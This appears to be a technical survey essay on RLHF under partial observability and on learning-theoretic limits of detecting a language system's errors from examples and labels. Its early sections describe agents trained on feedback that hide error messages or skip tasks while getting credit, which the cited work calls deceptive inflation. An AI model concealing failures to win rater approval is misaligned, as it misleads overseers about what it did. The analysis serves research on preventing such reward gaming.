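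The agent that suppresses errors shows deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and hidden failures happen half the time, so Ē⁺ is 1.5, compared with 0 for the agent that leaves errors visible. The agent that makes the hopeless attempt shows overjustification. It reduces Ē⁻ from 5.4 to 0 but loses 3.5 points of true return. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

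The central theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J with one that is best by J but not by J_obs. The policy that only looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the identity

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so both sides of the equation are larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

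This last step applies whatever the reason for the rater's error, including a lack of time or expertise. Lang (2024), in a blog post also titled *When Your AIs Deceive You*, applies it to answers that are either right or wrong, judged by raters who are sure of their verdicts. If training makes answers look better without making more of them correct, raters must accept a larger share of the wrong answers, reject a smaller share of the right ones, or both. Lang notes that an experiment by Wen and colleagues found the first effect but not the second.

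The theorem does not quantify the harm, and its two categories don't always match the ordinary meaning of their names. In another example, an agent has installed Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library. A successful installation adds nothing to the log by default, so it looks the same as no attempt. Success is worth 5 points more than skipping NumPy, and a visible failure is worth 1 point less. The agent can also produce a long, detailed log. When the installation succeeds, this log subtracts 1 point because the rater dislikes reading it. The chance of success is again 50%.

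If the rater is 90% confident that silence means success, training teaches the agent to skip the installation and still get credit for it, which is deceptive inflation. This behavior also meets the definition of overjustification, even though the agent justifies nothing, because an agent that never installs NumPy has no successes for the rater to underestimate. If the rater is only 10% confident, training selects the detailed log, which is overjustification in a more natural sense.

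A suboptimal policy can also be better than it looks. Suppose option A is worth 10 but looks the same as B, which is worth −100, while C is worth 5 but looks the same as D, which is worth 4. A rater who considers both members of each pair equally likely values A at −45 and C at 4.5. An agent trained on this feedback may choose C and earn 5, which is slightly more than the rater's estimate but 5 less than A would have earned.

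### What feedback reveals when beliefs are known

The learner in these examples misinterprets the feedback because it doesn't know that the rater's view is limited. Lang and colleagues next suppose that it knows the rater's beliefs exactly. The choice probabilities then give it V(o) for every observation, up to one constant, and it has to work backwards from these averages to the returns of individual trajectories. The identifiability theorem states that a return function G̃ would produce the same feedback as the true one, G, if and only if

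G̃ = G + G′ + c.

Here c is a constant, and G′ is a change in returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. G′ must also have an expected value of zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation. Equivalently, G′ belongs to ker B ∩ im Γ, where B is the matrix of the rater's beliefs and Γ is the matrix that turns rewards into returns. Lang and colleagues call this linear subspace the ambiguity. Unlike potential shaping, a change from this subspace can alter the best policy.

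In the NumPy example the ambiguity disappears. Only the log that shows just Python has two explanations, either that NumPy installed silently or that the agent skipped it. The rater who is 90% confident of success values this log at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5. The learner can separate the two explanations using trajectories in which the agent never installs Python. In one the agent stops immediately, and in another it tries to install NumPy and visibly fails. The rater recognises both, so comparing them shows that a failure lowers the return by 1 point relative to stopping. Because returns are sums of state rewards, the difference is the same after Python is installed. The rater values a visible failure after installing Python at −1, so skipping NumPy at that point must be worth 0. The equation 4.5 = 0.9x + 0.1 × 0 then gives x = 5 for a silent success.

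No such comparison helps in the CUDA example. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and no other trajectory contains either final state. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, returns of 111 with suppression and −89 without it have the same average as the true returns of 11 and 11. Even a learner with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs could therefore infer the wrong returns and train the agent to suppress errors.

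That mistake loses only half a point on average, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. Lang and colleagues describe a choice between three options, A, B and C. Suppose A has a return of −1,000 and C has a return of 10, but the rater cannot tell them apart and values both at their average, −495. The rater can recognise B, which has a return of 0. Returns of 1,000 for A and −1,990 for C also average −495, so they fit the feedback equally well. A learner that adopts them will choose A, with a regret of 1,010. Standard RLHF would choose B, with a regret of 10. A correct model of the rater's beliefs can therefore lead to a worse result than no model, unless the learner has a safe way to choose among the returns that fit the feedback.

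If some trajectories always look alike to the rater, there are more returns to determine than distinct observations, so the averages alone can't determine them all. The learner has to rely on extra structure, such as the assumption that returns are sums of state rewards.

Random noise in what the rater sees can be less harmful. Suppose two options are worth −1 and 2, and each produces its own signal two thirds of the time and the other option's signal otherwise. A rater who allows for this noise values the signals at 0 and 1. The learner can then solve two equations in two unknowns to recover the gap of 3 between the options.

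### Errors in the belief model

Nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly, so Lang and colleagues also ask what happens when the assumed belief matrix is off by a small amount ρ. If the ambiguity is zero, the error in the inferred returns satisfies

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares, or for a matrix the most it can stretch a vector. Q depends on the belief matrix and grows as the rater's observations become less informative about returns. The inferred returns therefore approach the true ones as ρ shrinks, and so does the true performance of the resulting policy.

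For realistic errors, the bound can be very loose. In the example where signals are right two thirds of the time, Q is 981. With an error of ρ = 0.01, the bound allows the inferred returns to be wrong by almost ten times the size of the returns themselves. A sharper bound in the paper, for cases with as many observations as trajectories, reduces this to 18%.

When observations carry little information, the learner's estimates are sensitive to small errors in the accuracy it assumes for them. If signals are right 51% of the time, the rater's valuations of them differ by only 2% of the true gap between the options. A learner that assumes the signals are right 52% of the time will infer a gap half as large as the real one.

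### Experiments with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on the two installation tasks. They fitted rewards to a simulated rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories, then computed the best policy for those rewards. In each setting, all ten training runs led to the same policy.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs |
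|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that it hides a failure | Suppresses errors (regret 0.5) | Suppresses errors (regret 0.5) |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that it hides a failure | Makes a visible attempt (regret 3.5) | Stops after the drivers (regret 0) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that it means success | Skips NumPy (regret 2) | Installs with the default log (regret 0) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% that it means success | Installs with the detailed log (regret 0.5) | Installs with the default log (regret 0) |

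*Source: policies from Lang and colleagues; regrets calculated from the rewards in their examples.*

Knowing the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four settings. The theory guarantees this only for the two NumPy settings, because the CUDA task remains ambiguous. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck. They also varied the rater's beliefs and the penalties to see when standard RLHF switches between behaviours. The switches came exactly where the theory predicted, with four exceptions, all for NumPy.

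These experiments confirm the calculations, but they cannot show how often such failures occur in practice, because the rater was a formula and the learner received the same beliefs that had generated the feedback.

### Testing the premises

The examples keep the rater's beliefs fixed while the agent's behaviour changes. Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater knew the policy and the environment and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the feedback would be correct on average. For example, a rater who knows that the agent always attempts CUDA with errors suppressed treats every silent log as a failure and values it at −5. The rater then values the policy at 3, its true value, and ranks it below the policy with visible errors. Such a rater could even judge policies without observing anything, by calculating their expected returns.

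Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. It also doesn't fit the usual training method, in which one reward model scores the outputs of a changing policy. The same silent log would need a score of −5 if the agent always suppresses errors and 1 if it always stops after installing the drivers. Real raters may learn from experience and become more suspicious after they discover a few hidden failures. In the first CUDA example, hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once suspicion exceeds 83%.

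The assumption that each state always produces the same observation is reasonable if the rater reads a stored log in full. It fails if the rater skims a long log and notices different lines each time. The learner then receives choice percentages averaged over everything the rater might have noticed, and because the Bradley–Terry curve is nonlinear, inverting those averages does not give the rater's average valuations. The theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification no longer applies directly, but the identifiability theorem still applies if the learner has access to what the rater saw.

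Bradley–Terry noise is an optimistic assumption, but replacing it would not always help. Lang and colleagues give an example in which standard RLHF fails to find the best policy however raters choose between observations. Outcome A is worth 0, B is worth −100 and C is worth 10, and B and C look identical. The agent can bring about A or B with certainty, but attempting C leads to A 10% of the time. Attempting C is still the best action, because it is worth 9 on average.

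Standard RLHF gives B and C the same reward because the rater cannot tell them apart. If that reward is higher than A's, the agent chooses B, which is certain to earn it. If it is lower, the agent chooses A. However the rater responds to what is visible, attempting C at best ties with the other choices.

The hardest premise to satisfy is that the learner knows the rater's beliefs. For every observation, it would need the probability the rater assigns to each trajectory that could have produced it, and these probabilities may differ between people. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the beliefs are part of the planner, so the learner cannot infer them from the same choices without further assumptions. Lang suggests that specifying them would probably take immense progress in neuroscience and psychology. Developers could instead pay for some evaluations in which raters see everything, or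 let raters question the system about what it did. Questioning helps only if the system's answers reflect the information it has, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

### Beliefs about features

Because people do not form probability distributions over every possible sequence of events, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. Each feature has a value to the rater, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of these values weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The rater's score for an observation is the same sum, computed with the feature strengths the rater believes are present. If the hand is only hovering but the rater rewards it because the ball seems to be in its grip, a learner that models this belief can attribute the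 reward to grasping instead of hovering.

Suppose the relevant features are "CUDA works" and "error concealed". After reading one log, the rater is certain that CUDA works and that no error is concealed, and gives the log a score of 10. After reading another, the rater believes that CUDA does not work and that there is a 50% chance of a concealed error, and gives it −3. The learner can infer that a working installation is worth 10 and a concealed error −6. It can then give −6 to a trajectory that definitely contains a concealed error, even if no rater has been certain of seeing one. If the rater never suspected concealment, the learner could not infer its value from the feedback.

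Lang and Forré prove the general result that feedback determines all returns if the feature strengths of every possible trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the strengths the rater believes are present after various observations. These beliefs don't have to be accurate, but they must be varied enough, and the learner has to know them. The theory also assumes that raters can state their scores directly.

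A learner that lacks the rater's exact features can use a substitute belief model if the substitute can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows, and if its own features meet the condition above. Lang and Forré show that a substitute can represent all these combinations when its features translate linearly into the rater's in a way that agrees with the rater's beliefs. They propose building one from the internal features of a large pretrained model, but leave experiments to future work.

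The approach helps only if the belief model is easier to learn than the values themselves. Lang and Forré point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" can always represent both the true returns and the feedback. But a developer would already need to know how good every trajectory is to specify that model.

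## Detecting errors from correct examples alone

An algorithm usually cannot learn to recognise false statements from true statements alone because, as Karbasi and colleagues prove, this is as hard as identifying the full set of true statements. Developers who cannot work out exactly what people want might still want such an algorithm, and true statements would be convenient training data because they are easy to collect in bulk, for example from textbooks.

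### Gold's game and Angluin's tell-tales

In 1967, E. Mark Gold posed the problem of identifying a set from examples of its members, partly because he was interested in how children learn to speak. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the forty years of research that followed. In this research, a "language" is a set of strings, so it can also be a set of true statements.

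The learner knows a collection of candidate sets, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its members one at a time in any order. The adversary may repeat examples, but must eventually reveal every member of K and nothing else. After each example, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the same candidate and that candidate is K. The collection is identifiable in the limit if a single learner succeeds for every K in the collection and every allowed sequence of examples.

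Some infinite collections are easy to identify. If K can be any finite set of whole numbers, the learner can guess the set of examples seen so far, which is correct once every member has appeared. But Gold proved that adding even one infinite set to this collection makes it unidentifiable. Suppose the extra candidate is the set of all whole numbers from 1 upwards. The adversary repeats 1 until the learner guesses {1}, then shows 2 and repeats both until the learner guesses {1, 2}, and so on. The learner has to make each of these guesses eventually, because K might be that finite set. If the adversary continues forever, every number appears, so K is the infinite set, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on it.

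Dana Angluin found the general condition in 1980. A tell-tale for a candidate L is a finite set T of its members such that no candidate L′ satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

In other words, no smaller candidate inside L contains all of T. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can safely guess L. If that guess is wrong, K has a member outside L, which the adversary must eventually reveal. In Gold's example, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers is itself a smaller candidate.

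With unlimited computing power, a learner can identify K in the limit exactly when every candidate has a tell-tale. A computable learner also needs a way to find the tell-tales, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) stresses. A procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale one by one is enough, even if it never signals that the list is complete. The learner then names the first candidate that contains all the examples seen so far and whose tell-tale members listed so far all appear among those examples.

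Small details can decide whether a collection is identifiable. Angluin studied sets of strings built from repeating blocks, such as "a, followed by any number of copies of b". The collection is identifiable if every block must appear at least once, but not if blocks may be left out and the alphabet has at least two symbols.

### The detection game

Karbasi and colleagues add an AI system to Gold's game and model it as the set G of everything it might assert. The detector receives the same examples as Gold's learner. It may also ask whether the system would assert a particular statement, and whether a particular candidate contains it. After each example the detector gives a verdict:

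dₜ = 1 if it judges that G ⊆ K (no errors), and dₜ = 0 otherwise.

A detector succeeds if all its verdicts are correct from some point on. It doesn't have to identify which output is wrong or indicate when its verdicts have become reliable. A collection allows detection if a single detector succeeds for every K in the collection, every order of examples and every system G.

Errors are hard to detect from correct examples because they lie outside K, and all the examples come from inside it. If the system asserts something that has not appeared among the examples, the assertion may be false, or it may be true but not yet presented by the adversary.

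### Why detection is as hard as identification

An identifier is easy to turn into a detector. The detector uses a fixed ordering of all possible statements, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. After t examples, it checks the first t statements against the identifier's current guess. If the system asserts one that the guess excludes, the detector reports an error. Once the identifier has settled on K, a system without errors passes every check. If the system asserts a false statement, say x₅₀₀, the detector reports an error at every step from the 500th onwards, or from the step when the identifier settles if that is later.

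The reverse construction treats each candidate set as a system's output. After t examples, the learner takes the first t candidates on the list and discards any that lack one of the examples. It runs the detector on each of the others and guesses the first candidate in which the detector finds no errors.

Suppose K is fourth on the list and does not appear earlier. If one of the first three candidates lacks a member of K, the adversary must eventually reveal that member, which rules the candidate out. Any other candidate ahead of K contains all of K and something extra. No example will contradict it, but a system that asserted everything in it would make errors, so the detector eventually flags it. The fourth candidate fits every example and contains nothing false, so the detector eventually clears it. Because there are only four candidates to settle, all these verdicts are final after some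 finite time, and the learner names K from then on.

The detector rules out hypotheses that are too large. Lange and colleagues point out that positive examples can never do this. They also describe identifiable collections for which a computable learner cannot avoid guessing hypotheses that are too large before it converges. A detector built on such a learner may report many times that a faulty system has no errors before its answers stop changing.

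### A case in which every detector fails

For example, a system might assert every statement in an infinite list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where either all the statements are true or exactly one is false. The detector has to decide whether the system ever makes an error.

The adversary starts by withholding statement 1 and revealing statements 2, 3, 4 and so on in order. If the detector never reports an error, the adversary never reveals statement 1, which is then the false statement that the detector has missed. The detector must therefore report an error at some point. When it does, the adversary reveals statement 1, withholds the next statement that has not yet appeared, and continues with the ones after it. The detector must eventually report an error again, and the adversary then reveals the withheld statement.

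If this continues without end, every statement appears, so all of them are true and the system makes no errors. Yet the detector reports an error infinitely often. A cleverer algorithm would also fail, because the adversary responds to whatever the detector does.

The collection is not identifiable because it includes the candidate in which every statement is true. This candidate has no tell-tale, since any finite set of true statements is also consistent with some other statement being false. Without it, the collection would be identifiable, which is a standard example in the survey by Lange and colleagues. The learner could guess that the lowest-numbered statement it had not yet seen was the false one, and this guess would eventually be right. A label marking the false statement as incorrect would also identify the correct candidate immediately.

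### The multiples of an integer

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their impossibility result with a different collection, in which each candidate is the set of multiples of some positive integer. Detection is possible for this collection, although they treat it as impossible.

Suppose K is the set of multiples of 6 and the first examples are 24, 36 and 30. The greatest common divisor of 24 and 36 is 12, so the learner first guesses the multiples of 12. The 30 lowers the greatest common divisor to 6, and no later example can change it. In general, each new greatest common divisor divides the previous one, so it can fall only finitely many times, and it stops at the right number because that number must eventually appear as an example. If a system asserts all multiples of 3, the detector now reports an error because 3 is not a multiple of 6. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation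 and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, likewise note that the greatest common divisor is all the information a learner needs for such a family.

Angluin's condition leads to the same conclusion. The number 6 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, since every candidate that contains 6 also contains every multiple of 6. The case looks hard because the multiples of 1, which are all the positive integers, fit any set of examples, so a learner that only discards contradicted candidates can never rule them out. A learner doesn't need to rule them out if it picks the smallest candidate that fits the examples.

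The mistake does not affect the theorem. The proof that detection and identification are equivalent does not use this example, and many other collections lack tell-tales, including the one with at most one false statement.

### Producing true statements is easier

A system that only has to produce true statements can avoid the ones it is unsure of. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's 2024 version of Gold's game, the algorithm sees the same examples but has to name a statement that has not yet appeared. It succeeds if all its statements are true from some point on. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite sets, meaning any collection whose sets can be put in a numbered list.

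When at most one statement is false, a generator can succeed by always asserting the statement numbered one above the highest example so far. If statement 7 is false, the generator may assert it while 6 is the highest example, but it never does so again once a higher-numbered example appears. From then on, all its assertions are correct, even though it never determines whether 7 is true, which a detector would have to do.

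This success usually requires leaving out some true statements. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, also require "breadth", meaning that the generator can produce every true statement it has not yet seen. They prove that, for most collections, a large class of language models, including those that predict one token at a time, cannot achieve breadth without producing false statements. Such a generator would have to include statement 7 if it is true and exclude it if it is false, so the adversary who defeats the detector also defeats this generator.

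Kleinberg and Wei later found an algorithm that, for every countable collection, covers a long-run share of at least half of the true statements. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may give the other half as examples first.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows the generator to keep making errors forever, as long as they are rare enough. For instance, it could make false statements at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. There would be infinitely many errors, but their share of all steps would fall to zero. Allowing such errors makes generation possible for some collections where it would otherwise fail, all of them uncountable, meaning too large to put in a numbered list. The paper also proves that for one uncountable collection, an adversary can stop any given algorithm from ever producing a new true statement.

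### Which assumptions matter

Kalavasis and colleagues replace the adversary who chooses the worst possible order with random draws from an unknown distribution in which every true statement has some chance of appearing, and identification remains impossible for most collections. Suppose a statement, if true, would appear once in 1,000 draws on average. The chance of missing it in 10,000 draws is about 1 in 22,000, so a detector given this frequency could treat the statement's absence as strong evidence that it is false. But under an unknown distribution, a true statement might have one chance in a billion. Someone designing the distribution to defeat a detector could make each doubtful statement so rare that it probably would not appear before the detector reported an error. The impossibility therefore holds even without a hostile source of examples, as long as the detector is given no limit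 on how rare a true statement can be.

The game also assumes a sharp and permanent line between true and false. Adding dates can handle statements whose truth changes over time, such as who is president of South Africa. Vague or contested claims are a bigger problem, because whether G lies inside K then has no definite answer. The absence of prompts matters less, because a question and its answer can form a single string, and K can contain every question paired with each of its correct answers.

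Restricting the game to countable collections helps the detector, if anything, because adding candidates can only make detection harder. The collection of all sets that a computer program can list is countable, because programs can be numbered. Shorter lists can make detection easier. With ten candidates, each has a tell-tale of at most nine statements, one to rule out each smaller rival. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for finite collections the chance of a wrong guess falls exponentially with the number of random examples. But the developer must know in advance that the truth is on the list.

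The assumption that the system can assert infinitely many statements also matters. A real chatbot has a maximum answer length, so it has finitely many possible outputs, and a trivial detector succeeds. It reports an error until every output it has checked has appeared among the examples. If all the outputs are true, they will all appear eventually, and if one is false, it never will. But until the examples have covered everything the system can say, the detector reports an error even if the system makes none. A detector can therefore succeed in the limit and still be useless in practice.

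The detector must also catch a single false statement among infinitely many true ones. Karbasi and colleagues suggest asking only whether the share of errors exceeds some threshold, and leave the question open. With a threshold of 10%, the case with at most one false statement becomes trivial, because the share of errors is always zero in the long run. Detection remains impossible in a variation where the even-numbered statements are all true, while the odd-numbered ones are either all true or true only up to some unknown point. A system that asserts everything then has an error rate of either zero or one half. The adversary reveals even-numbered statements and the first few odd-numbered ones until the detector reports a high error rate, then reveals the next odd-numbered statement, and repeats this forever, so the detector again never settles.

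### Small errors on random examples

A different standard uses random examples and tolerates a small error rate. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees random true statements and must then classify statements drawn from a wider distribution, which includes false ones. With high probability, its error rate must be small. The number of examples it needs may depend on the required accuracy and confidence, but not on which candidate is true or on the distribution. In Gold's game, by contrast, the number of examples needed may depend on both the target and the order of the examples.

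The natural strategy is to accept only the statements that are true under every remaining candidate. Ben-David and colleagues call this set the closure of the examples. It never contains a false statement, so the only risk is that it leaves out too many true ones. By a classical theorem, the condition for learning to be possible is that the sets formed by intersecting finitely many candidates have finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of statements for which these sets produce every possible combination of true and false.

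Statements of the form "this rope can hold n kilograms" may be true up to some maximum load and false above it or, as an idealisation, true for every n. If the system asserts them all, exact error detection is impossible, because the adversary can keep raising the highest load shown whenever the detector reports an error. However, the VC dimension is 1. A learner that accepts everything up to the heaviest load in 300 random examples has less than a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting more than 1% of true statements, weighted by how often they come up.

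A learner given multiples of an unknown integer will eventually find the integer, but no fixed number of examples guarantees a small error in every case, because the sets of multiples have infinite VC dimension. For any subset of 15, 10 and 6, some integer has multiples that include exactly those numbers from the list. The multiples of 1 include all three, those of 2 include only 10 and 6, those of 15 include only 15, those of 30 include none, and other integers give the four remaining subsets. The same construction works for lists of any length.

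| Possible truths | Detecting any error in the limit | Small error from a fixed number of random examples |
|---|---|---|
| All statements, or all but one | Impossible | Impossible |
| The first n statements, or all of them | Impossible | Possible |
| The multiples of some integer | Possible | Impossible |
| Any finite list of candidates | Possible | Possible |

Tolerance for errors does not help in the first row, even though at most one statement is false, because that statement may be the one people ask about most. Suppose it accounts for half of all questions, and the other half are spread evenly over a million true statements. After 1,000 examples, the learner cannot tell the false statement from the true ones it has not seen. Whether it accepts or rejects unseen statements, it will be wrong about half the time. Ten million examples would probably be enough here, but there could just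 as well be a trillion true statements, and then ten million examples would be too few.

Ben-David and colleagues' new results are about learners that must name one of the candidates, not an intersection of several. This is harder and sometimes requires randomness. Suppose exactly two statements are true, one of which is statement 0, and all the examples so far are of statement 0. A learner that always guesses statement 17 as the other fails badly if statement 17 is false and accounts for half of all questions. A learner that picks the other statement at random from a list of 100 possibilities has at most a 1% chance of choosing any particular false one. The exact requirement is that the candidates have finite VC dimension and that a list like this exists for every set of examples. The list's length may depend on how small the risk has to be, but not on the examples.

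*No Free Lunch* (Wu et al., 2025) recommends a similar restriction for generators. It shows that learning to avoid false statements has fundamental limits even when all the training data are true, and it overcomes these limits by assuming that the facts belong to a family of finite VC dimension. Developers would have to justify that assumption from what they already know about the subject.

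## What expert labels of errors make possible

If experts eventually label every possible statement as correct or incorrect, an algorithm can detect in the limit whether a system makes errors. Karbasi and colleagues prove this for every countable collection of candidate truths, including those for which correct examples alone are not enough. The proof is a few lines long, and its algorithm mostly looks statements up in a list.

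### The theorem and its proof

As before, an adversary picks the set K of true statements and the set G of statements the system would assert. This time it presents labelled pairs

(w₁, y₁), (w₂, y₂), (w₃, y₃), …

where w is a statement and its label y is 1 if the statement belongs to K and 0 if it does not. The adversary chooses the order, but every possible statement, true or false, must appear at some point with its correct label. The theorem states that for every countable collection, a single detector gives correct verdicts from some point on, for every K in the collection, every system G and every allowed order.

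After each new pair, the detector checks whether the system would assert any of the statements labelled 0 so far. If it would, the detector reports an error. Otherwise it reports no errors.

If everything the system asserts is true, the check never finds anything and the verdict is correct at every step. If the system asserts at least one false statement, that statement appears with the label 0 after finitely many steps. The check finds it at every step after that, so the verdict is correct from then on.

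This detector succeeds in the earlier case of an infinite list of statements that are either all true or all true except one, because the adversary must now present the doubtful statement with a label that shows whether it is true. For example, if the system asserts every statement and only statement 5,000 is false, a detector that receives the statements in order reports no errors for the first 4,999 steps and an error from step 5,000 onwards.

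### What the labels do

The detector relies on the labels and never uses the list of candidate truths, so the proof would still hold if that list were uncountable or if the detector had no list at all. The detector also doesn't use labels of 1, so a list of all false statements would work just as well.

The detector does not generalize from labels. If an expert marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as incorrect, the detector will catch a system that asserts that sentence, but it will not catch one that asserts only "Australia's capital is Sydney" until an expert labels that sentence too. Labels on statements the system would never assert do not affect the verdict, so correcting any number of arithmetic errors does not help test a system that is wrong only about history.

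The theorem assumes that the detector can find out whether the system would assert a given statement. A language model usually gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so on a literal reading G contains everything and every model makes errors. A developer would have to set a threshold, for example by counting an answer as asserted only if its probability exceeds one in a million.

A result about a related problem shows that labels of errors can break the link between detecting errors and identifying K. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies a learner that sees examples of a language and, separately, examples of harmful strings, and must identify the safe part of the language. The examples of the language can include harmful strings, so a string's presence among them does not show that it is safe.

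The proof centers on a numbered list of doubtful strings, of which either all or only the first few are harmful. Whenever the learner guesses that only the first n are harmful, the adversary reveals that the next one is too. If the learner stops making such guesses, the adversary stops revealing harmful strings, and the learner is wrong about where they end. If the learner keeps making them forever, all the strings are harmful and it has been wrong infinitely often.

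Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute this failure to missing negative examples. But in their construction, every harmful string eventually appears on the list of harmful examples, while no string is ever labeled safe. The lookup detector therefore succeeds even though identification is impossible. If a system would produce string 40 and that string is harmful, the detector will eventually find it on the list.

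Missing negative examples can also cause failure. For any collection where correct examples are not enough, detection remains impossible after adding a batch of statements that are false under every candidate, because labels for that batch give the detector no new information.

### Detecting errors and certifying their absence

The detector reports an error only when it has a specific false statement as evidence, and that report is final. Until then it reports no errors, whether the system is clean or its false outputs have not come up yet, so that report is provisional. The detector changes its report at most once, but there is no limit on how long that takes, since the adversary can present any number of other statements first. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a system is clean, even after a developer has seen a billion labels and no error.

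A detector that also uses the list of candidate truths can sometimes do better. Suppose each candidate makes exactly one statement in an infinite list false. Once an expert marks statement 7 as incorrect, all the others must be true, so the detector can certify any system that never asserts statement 7.

In *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) work out when a generator can eventually certify that everything in its current, infinite set of outputs is true, without ever certifying this wrongly. At each step, it receives a correct example and may use a membership query to check whether one statement of its choice is true.

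They prove that certification is possible if and only if every candidate truth K has a finite set of true statements P and a finite set of false statements N such that all candidates agreeing with K about P and N share infinitely many true statements. In the case with exactly one false statement, N can contain just that statement and P can be empty. Without queries, no finite number of correct examples would be enough, because any statement that has not appeared might be the false one.

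Queries do not always help. Mansouri and colleagues construct a collection that can be read as an infinite list of pairs, each containing a statement and its negation. Either the statement is true in every pair, or the negation is true in exactly one pair. Suppose the generator has checked 1,000 pairs and found the statement true each time. Pair 1,001 might still be reversed, and so might any later pair, so the generator can certify only the 1,000 statements it has checked. However many queries it makes, it can certify only finitely many statements.

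Detecting errors in the same collection is easy and needs no labels of errors. The learner assumes that no pair is reversed until a negation appears among the correct examples. If one pair is reversed, its negation is true and must eventually appear, so the learner eventually switches to the right answer. If no pair is reversed, the learner is right from the first step, although it can never prove that no pair is reversed.

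### How many outputs to check

The theorem gives no deadline because it lets an adversary choose the order of the labels. Random sampling gives one. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a system's outputs is wrong, and experts correctly label n outputs drawn independently from those it produces in use. The chance that they see no error is

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

This falls to 5% at n ≈ 3,000, so about 3,000 labels give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The number of labels needed does not depend on the number of possible outputs or the list of candidate truths. Sampling needs no restrictions on the candidates because it tests one fixed system rather than learning a rule that covers other statements.

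If 3,000 sampled outputs are all correct, the developer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not that it is zero. The same test would miss an error rate of one in a million 99.7% of the time, and finding at least one error with 95% probability would take about 3 million labels. At that error rate, a chatbot that gave ten million answers a day would make about ten errors a day. The result applies only to the mix of questions that the experts sampled and to the version of the system that answered them.

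The number of labels needed depends on where the labelled statements come from. If experts label statements from a source other than the system, and the system would assert only 1% of them, then 99 labels in 100 don't help find its errors. With the same error rate among the statements it would assert, it would take 300,000 labels to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

Unlike the lookup detector, practical detectors generalise, so they need fewer labels. Developers train them on labelled answers, hoping they learn signs of error that also appear in new answers. *PARALLAX* (2026) tests several such detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Two came close to their best performance with 250 labelled answers, while a third did not reliably beat chance with fewer than 500.

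*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a text classifier trained from scratch on another dataset needed many more labelled examples to detect errors well. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most errors and raises few false alarms, was 0.01 with 2,100 labelled examples, 0.70 with 5,300, and 0.95 with the full 21,000.

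These numbers are small enough to be practical, but they were measured on particular benchmarks. We can't tell from them how many labels a detector would need on a new subject, or whether it would catch an unfamiliar kind of error. The theorem doesn't answer these questions either, because its detector has no meaningful error rate on unlabelled statements.

### What a limited number of questions can do

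Experts can label only finitely many statements, which raises the question of what a fixed number of labels adds. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju introduced membership queries into the theory of generation in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), partly to model feedback in RLHF. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang then proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) that a fixed number of queries does not make generation in the limit possible for any additional collections.

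The proof converts an algorithm that asks an expert a fixed number of questions into one that needs no expert. Whenever the original algorithm would ask about a statement, the new one treats the statement as false unless it has already appeared among the correct examples. If that answer is wrong, the statement will appear later, and the new algorithm starts again with the corrected answer. Because the number of questions is fixed, it can start again only finitely many times, and after that it behaves as if an expert had answered.

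This argument does not depend on what the algorithm does with the answers, so it also applies to error detection. If detection in the limit is impossible with an endless supply of correct examples, adding expert labels for a million statements of the detector's choice does not make it possible. When at most one statement is false, the adversary lets the detector use its million questions on true statements, then applies its earlier strategy to the rest.

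Bai and colleagues show that with unlimited queries, however, an algorithm that asks one question at every step can identify the truth in every countable collection. It asks about the statements in order and always guesses the first candidate on its list that fits all the answers and examples so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the right one differs from it on some statement, so the algorithm rules that candidate out by the time it has asked about that statement. For example, suppose the list starts with "all true", followed by "all but statement 1", "all but statement 2" and so on. If statement 7 is the false one, the algorithm guesses correctly from the seventh question at the latest.

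Queries also protect against bad examples. Bai and colleagues construct a collection in which generation is possible from correct examples but impossible if the adversary can insert a single incorrect one. *Language Generation with Feedback*, a 2026 paper by Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, shows that generators with feedback can tolerate any amount of contamination in the examples and a finite number of wrong answers in the feedback.

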